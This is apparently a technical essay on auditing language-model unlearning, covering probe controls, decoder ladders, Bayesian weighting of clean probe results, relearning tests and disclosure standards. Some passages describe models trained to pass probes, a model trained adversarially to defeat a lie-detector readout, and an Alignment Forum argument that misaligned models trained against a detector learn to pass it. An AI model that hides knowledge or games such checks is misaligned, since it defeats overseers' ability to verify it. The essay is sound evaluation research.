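A researcher who changes the loss weights after seeing a bad score from a held-out probe, or trains for longer until the score improves, has also used the probe to select the model, even if informally. It is safer to keep one set of decoders for development and another that nobody runs until the model is final.

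Searching over *decoders* biases the result in the opposite direction. Ten probes that guess at random on 200 balanced two-way questions would average 50%, but the best of them would score about 55% if their errors were independent. Reporting the strongest of several adversaries, as Akbari and colleagues do, is still a sensible way to look for leaks, but the auditor should run the same search on the reference model and compare the two highest scores.

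### When a nonlinear decoder misses the information

A nonlinear decoder can represent more functions than a linear one, but training it may not find the right function. Akbari and colleagues had this problem with a simplified version of Obliviator that used one encoder with four hidden layers and no repeated rounds. Their neural-network adversaries, with two hidden layers of 128 units, scored at chance on its output, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel reached about 80% on the same vectors.

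They then used Obliviator's second step to reduce the number of dimensions, and the networks did about as well as the kernel machine. That step selects functions that don't covary with the unwanted label, so it is unlikely to have added the label to the vectors. The information was already there, and the networks had failed because they were hard to train.

Fitting a support vector machine is a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The result still depends on settings such as the kernel's width, so an auditor should try several. Akbari and colleagues also tested random forests and a network with five hidden layers, and neither beat their standard set of adversaries. A kernel machine can still miss information that a neural network finds, as the Gaussian-kernel classifier did with gender after INLP.

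Akbari and colleagues suggest also looking at training accuracy. If a flexible network can't fit its training examples, the classes probably overlap. They found that training accuracy fell to near chance as erasure progressed. But training accuracy is also low when a network gets stuck giving nearly the same output for every example, so low accuracy is persuasive only if the network is known to train well on similar vectors.

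An auditor can test this by planting a signal. Take the unlearned model's hidden states, give each question an invented label $s$ and an unrelated random sign $a$, and add

$$\delta\,(a\,p + s a\,q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are directions at right angles and $\delta$ sets the strength. This is the four-point code from earlier, so a linear probe should learn almost nothing about $s$. A good nonlinear decoder should recover it once $\delta$ is large enough. If the decoder can't find a planted signal about as strong as the birthplace signal in the original model, its clean result on the real question means very little.

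Small forget sets make the search harder. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million products of two different coordinates. With 320 training questions, the best-matching product will have a correlation of about 0.3 with a random label by chance, so a weaker real signal is easy to miss. Reducing the dimensions first, fitting on the much larger retain set, or starting a network from a good linear solution can help.

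### When the decoder supplies the answer

A probe can also score well without reading much from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main task was to predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can only do well on this task by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

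| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is hardly better than the linear probe at the real task, but much better at memorising. Much smaller hidden layers and the right amount of weight decay made probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting, did not reliably do so.

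In a TOFU-style audit, the control task would give each author a random birthplace. A large probe could memorise these birthplaces, just as it could memorise the real ones. Hewitt and Liang note that memorisation only helps with words that occur in the training data. Keeping all questions about an author on the same side of the train-test split therefore prevents memorisation from raising the probe's test score.

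Even with the split, the probe can use shortcuts, such as learning which towns are common or inferring a birthplace from an author's name. The retain-only reference model accounts for both, because its hidden states contain the same names and its probe is trained on the same labels. Suppose a probe gets 62% on the unlearned model, 51% on a control with random labels, and 60% on the reference model. Its selectivity is 11 points, but its accuracy is only 2 points higher than on a model that never learned the facts.

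Other controls can test for a single shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a chain of written reasoning will help a model recover an answer. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting only position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. An unlearning audit that mixes questions with unfinished sentences could likewise shuffle the birthplace labels within each format.

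WMDP has no retain-only reference model, so an auditor needs a substitute. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) measures whether a model's internals show recognition of the correct answer, using items the model doesn't know as a baseline. The method recovered answers from models that were concealing them. In unlearned models, including some released by other groups, recognition fell to the baseline. The researchers also found that a model trained adversarially to hide its recognition could defeat the method. It is therefore a useful check only on models whose training loss did not include a similar readout.

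### Two ladders of decoders

Running decoders in order of strength helps show whether a gain comes from the model or from the decoder. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) did this for image networks in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They measured how much of a layer's input a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output, and compared trained layers with layers that had random weights.

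Their first decoder is linear, and they compute its weights exactly. The others add a small neural network whose width is 1, 4 or 16 times the number of output channels. The added network initially contributes nothing, so each decoder starts from the best linear solution. They also stop training early to limit overfitting. This is a good remedy for the training failures described above. As a control, they trained the same decoders on shuffled targets.

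Before running the study, Spiridonov and colleagues set two quality standards for the decoders. At least 80% of layers should show almost no gain from the 4-times to the 16-times decoder, and at least 90% should score below 0.1 on the shuffled control, where 1 is perfect reconstruction. The decoders failed both standards, with 63% of the 60 cases meeting the first and 58% meeting the second. Wider decoders helped most in layers that compress their input heavily, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat the scores for those layers as lower bounds.

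The comparison between trained and random layers was much more stable. It had the same sign with the linear and the widest decoder in 18 of 20 cases, with a median change of 0.010. For unlearning, this supports comparing each decoder's score with its score on the reference model, instead of treating any one decoder's score as final. But nobody had trained these image networks to defeat linear decoders. In a model trained that way, the comparison could easily change between the linear and nonlinear decoders, and that change would be the main thing to look for.

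Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a ladder on six language models and 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a verb's past tense. For each task, he subtracted the average hidden state without examples from the average after 15 worked examples. Adding the resulting vector to a hidden state often steered the model into doing the task.

In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked but the logit lens couldn't find the answer at any layer. On the capitals task with Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, but the correct token was among the lens's top ten for only 5.6% of unsteered prompts, even at the best layer.

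Nadaf then trained a probe with 1,024 hidden units. He kept all prompts about the same input on one side of the train-test split and trained a second probe on shuffled labels as a control. The real probe succeeded if it put the right answer in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by 5 points, which it did in 5 of the 10 cases. For the capitals, it scored 39.6% and the control 12.5%, so the hidden states contained information that the lens had missed.

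The control was essential on a task about the colours of objects, where the probe scored between 82% and 88% across the six models but the control scored between 88% and 99%. There are only about eight common colours, so a list of ten likely answers usually includes the right one. More generally, of the 591 probes that fitted their training data almost perfectly, 426 scored below 10% on new inputs.

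Nadaf counts the other five cases as invisible to every decoder he tried. Three of them are colour tasks, for which the test was too easy to be informative. The colour control scored above 95% in three of the six models, so even a perfect probe couldn't have beaten it by 5 points. An auditor should check that a control scores low enough for a real signal to show, or use a stricter measure such as first-choice accuracy.

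The ladder also shows that a stronger decoder can miss what a simpler one finds. On past tenses in Mistral 7B, the logit lens scored 100% and the trained probe 0%, probably because most verbs have their own past tense, so the correct test answers rarely or never appeared among the training labels. The logit lens avoids this problem because its weights come from the model's own output layer. Similarly, if Holm were the only author from Tromsø, a classifier trained on other authors would have no examples from which to learn "Tromsø".

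The gap between steering and decoding may be partly due to how Nadaf scored them. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but checked the lens only for the answer's first token at the end of the prompt. On the capitals task, the lens score never exceeded 7.8%, even after successful steering. At the last layer the lens gives the model's own output, so either the steered model must often have started with another token, or Nadaf checked for the wrong one. Both possibilities are good reasons to probe several token positions, including those within the answer.

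Decoding his vectors through the output layer mostly gives unrelated tokens, not the answers. This suggests that the vectors specify the task and the model's weights supply the capital. A hidden state from a prompt that fails to trigger the task could therefore show no trace of the answer even though the weights still store it.

### Simple probes or the best available

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang prefer selective probes, which tend to be simple, because a large probe may score well by learning the task itself rather than by finding information in the model's hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction and recommend the best-performing probe. They argue that if the goal is to estimate mutual information, learning the task is no different from finding the information in the hidden states.

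They propose control functions instead of control tasks. A control function $c$ removes some information from the hidden state $R$, for example by keeping only the identity of the current word and discarding its context. The gain is the information that the full hidden state adds:

$$G = I(S;R) - I\big(S;c(R)\big).$$

They used BERT's hidden states to estimate the gain for part of speech in 11 languages. In six of them, BERT scored no higher than a control that ignored context. The true gain can't be negative, but an estimate can be if the probe trains less well on the full hidden states than on the control. An unlearning audit has the same problem. If the unlearned model's hidden states have unusually large norms, as they do after RMU, a probe may train badly on them and well on the reference model's, and the auditor will underestimate the leak.

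Control tasks have a weakness too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) turns the probing task into a prompt and reports 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By the usual measure the method isn't selective, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The researchers concluded that control accuracy needn't come from the probe alone. A random tag for each word is still a function of the word, and hidden states usually make the word easy to identify. Unlearning may make authors harder to identify, which would lower the control score without changing the probe's capacity.

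A third approach avoids choosing a probe size by hand. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be described using the hidden states. The description is long if the probe has to memorise each label and short if it can use a simple regularity. The researchers found that this measure doesn't need the tuning that selectivity does.

The case for powerful probes is stronger in unlearning than in ordinary probing. Hewitt and Liang worried about misreading high scores, but unlearning claims rest on low scores, which a weak probe easily produces. An attacker also has no reason to prefer a simple decoder. Auditors should therefore use selectivity to interpret a detection, not to decide which decoders to try.

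Yet a decoder can be too strong, because an ideal one could look up Holm's birthplace even from the reference model's hidden states. A reasonable rule is to use the strongest decoder that must still learn from limited data and answer questions about new authors, and then subtract its score on the reference model.

### A verification set

Suppose a researcher has trained a TOFU-style model against linear probes at layer 20 and claims that it has forgotten 20 authors. The auditor should first get the final model and seal the questions about ten of the forgotten authors. The auditor should also run every decoder on the retain-only reference model and on the original model, where the run shows whether the decoder can find the knowledge.

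True and false statements, such as "Daria Holm was born in Tromsø" and "Daria Holm was born in Bergen", are a convenient test. The decoder reads the hidden state at the end of the statement and predicts whether it is true. Because it predicts truth rather than a town, it needn't have seen Tromsø as a label. The auditor can also balance the data so that each town appears equally often in true and false statements. Fitting the decoder on retained authors provides plenty of data without revealing any forgotten answers. But unlearning may have changed the model's encoding of the forgotten authors only, so the auditor should train a second version on the ten forgotten authors who are not sealed.

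| Step | Decoder | If it clearly beats the reference model | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The frozen training probe | Training missed its own target | Very little, because this is a training score |
| 2 | A refit linear probe | The signal rotated or shifted, or the training probe lagged | There is no sign of a linear trace at this site |
| 3 | Gaussian-kernel machines with a range of settings, then small networks that start from the linear solution | The knowledge is still there in nonlinear form | These decoders can't read it, provided that they found the planted signal |
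| 4 | The decoders from steps 2 and 3 at other layers, token positions, prompt formats and languages | The knowledge has moved, or unlearning covered only some prompts | The search has covered these sites but no others |
| 5 | A generative probe that starts from the output layer and trains on retained authors | The hidden states still help to produce the answer | The probe can't write the answer, though it might still recognise it |
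| 6 | A family that nobody has used on this model, such as a small attention-based probe over all positions, run once on the sealed authors | The earlier clean results depended on the decoders used | The clean results extend to a decoder that influenced no earlier choice |

The checks are ordered roughly from closest to the training to furthest from it, so the first one to detect the knowledge also suggests how that knowledge survived. For example, a linear probe might miss whether a statement is true because unlearning stopped the model from comparing the town in the statement with its stored knowledge. The nonlinear decoder in step 3 can detect that case because it can make the comparison itself.

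If a decoder finds something in steps 2 to 5, the auditor should repeat that one test on the sealed authors with the same settings, because the search covers so many decoders and sites that some will beat the reference model by luck. If the result repeats on the sealed authors, it is enough to reject the claim of removal, even if every other decoder found nothing. If a decoder fails on both forgotten and retained authors, the auditor should report damage to the model and treat the forgetting result as inconclusive.

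The sealed set also limits how small a leak the audit can detect. With 200 independent statements and accuracies near 50%, the difference between the unlearned and reference models has a standard error of about 5 points if their errors are unrelated, so a leak of 5 points would often go unnoticed. Adding statements about the same ten authors helps less than adding authors, because a decoder that correctly classifies one statement about Holm will probably classify others correctly too.

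## How much does a clean probe result tell us about removal?

A clean probe result should raise our confidence that unlearning removed the knowledge, but how much depends on how often a model that only suppresses the knowledge would also pass. When the researcher has trained against the probe, such a model may pass nearly every time.

### Bayes' rule with illustrative numbers

Assume that the knowledge is either removed or suppressed. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of removal after a clean result:

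$$\frac{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{suppressed}\mid\text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{removed})}{P(\text{suppressed})}\times\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{removed})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{suppressed})}.$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. The table starts from even odds and assumes that a model without the knowledge passes 95% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for unlearned models.

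| Evidence | Chance of passing if suppressed | Belief in removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 |
| Clean result from an independent probe | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Clean result from a probe used in training | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus a clean result from a held-out decoder | 0.90, then 0.50 | 0.67 |

A clean result on the independent probe raises the odds of removal from 1 to about 3.2, because $0.95/0.30 \approx 3.2$. A clean result on the training probe hardly changes them, because $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$. The held-out decoder multiplies the odds by a further 1.9.

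The probability of removal after a clean result also depends on how likely removal seemed beforehand. Someone who thinks that only one unlearning method in ten removes anything would raise that probability from 0.10 to 0.26 after a clean result from the independent probe, but only to about 0.105 after one from the training probe.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same argument about tests for misaligned AI. In its example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If a researcher saves the test for the end, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the researcher trains against the test, the chance probably stays near 10%, because misaligned models can easily learn to pass.

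The post also considers a researcher who throws away each failing model and tries another idea until one passes. The chance is still 50%, because every attempt is a fresh draw. A commenter objected that the attempts are probably correlated, and in unlearning they often will be. Twenty versions of a model usually come from one method with different settings. Suppose the method suppresses the knowledge in all twenty, and each version passes an independent probe 30% of the time. The chance that at least one passes is

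$$1 - 0.7^{20} \approx 0.999.$$

A researcher who publishes only the passing version therefore gives us almost no evidence. Reporting how many versions passed would be very informative, since we would expect about 19 passes if the method removes the knowledge and about 6 if it suppresses it.

The figure of 0.67 also assumes that the held-out decoder's misses are unrelated to other misses. Suppose half of all suppressed models keep the birthplace at layer 20 in a nonlinear form, and the other half reveal it only under a different prompt. A good kernel probe at layer 20 catches only the first half, so its miss rate is 50%. A second nonlinear decoder on the same layer and prompts would add nothing, because every suppressed model that passed the first would also pass the second. Treating the two as independent would wrongly raise the estimated probability of removal to 0.79. Testing a different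 prompt would be much more useful, because it could catch the models that the first decoder missed.

### Why a detection is stronger evidence

Under the same assumptions, the independent probe detects suppressed knowledge 70% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when the knowledge has been removed. A detection therefore lowers the estimated probability of removal from 0.50 to 0.07.

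An auditor can strengthen this evidence further by running the audit on several retain-only models to measure how often it raises false alarms. If the auditor also uses the controls from the previous section, one detection can be close to conclusive, because a single decoder that reliably beats the reference model refutes a claim of removal.

A clean result is hard to strengthen because we don't know how often probes miss knowledge that is still in the model. Measuring that miss rate would require models that hide knowledge in the ways this training might produce, and nobody knows what those ways are. A planted signal gives the miss rate only for the form of hiding the auditor thought of. A clean result therefore applies to the decoders, layers and prompts tested, and extends to others only as far as we have reason to think they would also fail to recover the knowledge.

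### What "clean" is measured against

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, show why a probe score of zero, or one no better than random guessing, shouldn't automatically count as clean in image classifiers. They tested seven unlearning methods meant to remove one class, aeroplanes, using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their reference was a network trained from scratch without the aeroplanes.

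The researchers froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer, using all ten original labels. They also ran a membership inference test and a relearning test, in which they fine-tuned the network on five aeroplane images until it recognised at least 90% of new aeroplane images.

| Model | Aeroplanes the probe recognises | Membership inference score | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
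| Original | 98.2% | 81.1 | – |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 45.1% | 26.3 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 40.2 | 4–5 |
| SSD | 70.2% | 4.9 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 11.0 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 4.2 | Not reached |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 10.8 | – |

All five unlearned networks in the table recognised essentially no aeroplanes in their own output, but probes on four of them recognised 70% to 83% of the aeroplanes, far more than probes on the retrained network did.

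The retrained network scores 45.1%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. It had probably learned features from birds and ships that also help identify aeroplanes, and the probe was trained on aeroplane images. An auditor who required 10% would therefore reject even a perfect unlearning method. A method that lowered the score to 10% would have overshot, which is suspicious for the same reason that MUSE penalises an abnormally high loss on the forget set.

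The membership scores show such an overshoot. Yong and colleagues mark lower scores as better, but Amnesiac and SSD scored 4.2 and 4.9, far below the retrained network's 26.3. These low scores suggest that the two networks retained unusually little information about the aeroplanes, yet a trace of them was still readable on another test.

Training involves chance, so one retrained model isn't quite enough as a reference. Yong and colleagues trained ten with different random seeds and measured how much they differed. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities between images in two networks, and is 1 if the patterns match. For aeroplanes, pairs of retrained networks scored between 0.777 and 0.836. SCRUB averaged 0.517 against them, although its probe score was within a point of the reference.

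They treat the range as a one-sided test. A model outside it is detectably different from a retrained one, but for a model inside it, they report "no signature" and explicitly don't certify forgetting. The rule is sensible for probes too, but they list only one retrained network's probe score, so we can't tell how unusual 46.0% or 50% would be.

A low CKA is also weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than a high probe score, because an unlearned network starts from the original's weights, so its hidden states could differ from a retrained network's for reasons unrelated to aeroplanes. An image class is a much broader target than one author's birthplace.

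### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Other tests bypass hidden states and try to make the model use the knowledge again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed the clearest of these, along with a useful definition of removal. Imagine that a coin toss had decided whether the training text placed Daria Holm's birth in Tromsø or Bergen. If $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the knowledge is gone when

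$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

so that the weights contain no information about the coin. This avoids the earlier difficulty with mutual information, because the training text varies instead of the question. A model that never saw any text about Holm meets the definition exactly.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test they call retraining on T:

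1. Collect facts that are practically impossible to infer from one another, and split them at random into $T$ and $V$.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$.
4. Test it on $V$.

If unlearning only taught the model to withhold this kind of fact, fine-tuning on $T$ may also make it stop withholding the answers in $V$. The facts are independent, so the fine-tuning shouldn't teach the model those answers. The researcher can therefore use far more data than in an ordinary relearning test. Here, $T$ has 628 questions and $V$ has 157.

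The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set), and training on incorrect answers. The datasets included the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions filtered out. Unlearning used plain text, but retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method that changed the model's behavior in only one format would not pass the test.

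When unlearning lowered retain accuracy by at most 5%, retraining brought accuracy on $V$ for facts from the model's original training back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. With RMU on the years dataset, accuracy also recovered when unlearning was strong enough to cut retain accuracy to 25%, so the retain loss wasn't what had prevented removal.

The 88% figure somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, the recovered model would score 88% of that, or 52.8%. Measured from the guessing level of 25%, it would still have recovered 79% of the original model's knowledge.

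Deeb and Roger also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues published, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. Linear probes had found almost nothing in Li and colleagues' RMU models, so this is a case of a clean probe result on a model that still had much of the knowledge.

#### Controls and a different result for new facts

A fourth dataset paired random names with random birth years, and the researchers first had to teach it to the model. After unlearning by gradient difference or by training on incorrect answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, though it recovered much more after RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining. Some of its margin over guessing may be luck, because this was the highest score the researchers could get. A recovery rate under 35% is therefore close to what complete ignorance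 would produce.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, in a way that is easy to reverse, and they recommend testing unlearning on facts from the original training. They tried only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, but their warning applies to much of the evidence about unlearning. TOFU models learn their fictional authors by fine-tuning, so PARS's relearning scores on TOFU may be weak evidence about knowledge from pretraining.

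To check that the test could find hidden facts, they built a model that certainly contained some. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on $T$ quickly brought it back to 83%. Probe audits need a positive control like this.

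Deeb and Roger's test detects only one kind of hiding. They expect it to miss hidden facts if a method hides each one in a separate part of the model, since undoing the change for some facts would not undo it for others. They state that passing the test doesn't guarantee removal.

### When relearning tests mislead

A relearning test can also introduce the knowledge it detects. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each TOFU author and gave them to Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. Fine-tuning on 100 to 500 questions significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions about authors it had never encountered. The dataset evidently contains patterns that help with guessing, and without a reference model, a tester would mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

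Prompts may have the same problem. Earlier researchers used a search to find a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. Such a string can hold $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying 55% of the answers to 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain those answers.

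This shows only that there was enough room. The search had used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct way to learn the other answers. Feng and colleagues therefore overfitted a small Llama model on the test questions, then optimised a string on that model with seven samples. Adding the string raised the *original* small model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers across, but it may also have helped the original model use information it already contained. Optimising a string on a model not trained on the test questions would help separate these explanations.

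Their results on answer formats are harder to dismiss. With one optimised string, accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. Fine-tuning also restored the letter score but not the score based on the text of each answer, particularly for models unlearned with negative preference optimisation. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning, so the format can make unlearning look either more or less successful than it was.

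#### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

The objection about teaching is weakest when the fine-tuning data contain nothing relevant. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* fine-tuned its unlearned Llama 3 8B models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

| Unlearning method | WMDP biology, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
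| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

The RMU model can't have learned virology from school mathematics, so the recovery of its virology performance is strong evidence that most of the knowledge had survived. The gradient difference model improved as much on general questions as on biology. That looks more like the repair of a badly damaged model, so it's unclear how much hazardous knowledge had survived.

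Damage to a model can also make its relearning result look clean. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B raised the accuracy of the RMU version by 27 points. The attack recovered little from models whose general behaviour had collapsed, and they appeared resistant because of that collapse.

Even a healthy model may fail to relearn for reasons other than removal. The Amnesiac network in the aeroplane experiment never relearned within the allowed time, although a linear probe could recognise 74.7% of the aeroplanes. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) argues that a failed relearning attack does not imply safety, and develops a stronger attack.

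Comparison with a retrained model again helps interpret the results. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that accuracy on the forget set recovered in models from a wide variety of unlearning methods, but stayed at 50% in a model retrained without that set. In *UNO* (2025), after the same short attack, unlearned generators produced less of the forgotten class than a retrained one on MNIST, but more of it on CelebA. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 images, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but a researcher who tested only on MNIST could have reached the wrong conclusion about the methods.

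### Combining probes with behaviour

Probes and relearning tests fail for different reasons, so they are more useful together. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) combines them for models that write code, which developers may want to stop using functions that a software library has retired. The study applied four unlearning recipes to models of about 7 billion parameters and tested the models in six ways, from direct prompts to probes at every layer.

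The unlearning recipes suppressed the old functions under direct prompting. But at every stage of unlearning, linear probes could distinguish old from current usage about as well as in the original model. A small amount of fine-tuning also made the models write the old functions again, across two model families and two libraries.

Either result alone would be open to doubt. A probe might tell old calls from current ones because their text differs, even in a model that had never learned which was which. Fine-tuning might teach an old function afresh rather than recover it. It would be something of a coincidence if both explanations applied, so the two results together make suppression much more likely. Running both tests on a model trained without the old functions would show how much of each result these explanations account for.

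### What to disclose and what to claim

Readers can't estimate the chance that suppressed knowledge would have passed unless they know how much the check overlapped with the training. A report on an unlearned model should therefore disclose the following:

| Disclosure | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The layers, token positions, prompts, facts and probe families in the training loss | To tell training scores from independent checks |
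| Every decoder whose score influenced the settings, the stopping point or the choice of model | To know which decoders were really held out |
| How many versions the researcher trained, and how many passed | To allow for selection |
| The reference models' scores and how much they vary | To know what a clean score is, and to notice scores that are too low |
| The weakest planted signal each decoder found | To judge what a clean result could have missed |
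| The data used in relearning tests, and how much the reference model gained from them | To separate recovered knowledge from new learning |

Feng and colleagues also propose an "injection budget" (a stated limit on how much information a test may add to the model) and a table of leakage across answer formats. Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers state whether a method aims to remove knowledge or only make it harder to access, and that they release the model so others can test it.

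If the audit of the TOFU-style model finds nothing, the evidence would support a claim like this: "The researcher trained the model against linear probes at layer 20. On statements about ten sealed authors, refit linear probes and Gaussian-kernel machines at layers 16 to 24 scored within 5 points of their scores on the retain-only reference model. Fine-tuning on the other ten forgotten authors did not widen the gap."

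A clean probe result would not support the claim "Probes confirm that the model no longer knows where Daria Holm was born." That claim covers decoders and prompts that nobody tried, and it is about one person, while the result is an average over ten sealed authors. A decoder that was right 90% of the time about Holm and 50% of the time about each of the other nine would average 54%, which is within the stated 5 points of the reference model's 50%.
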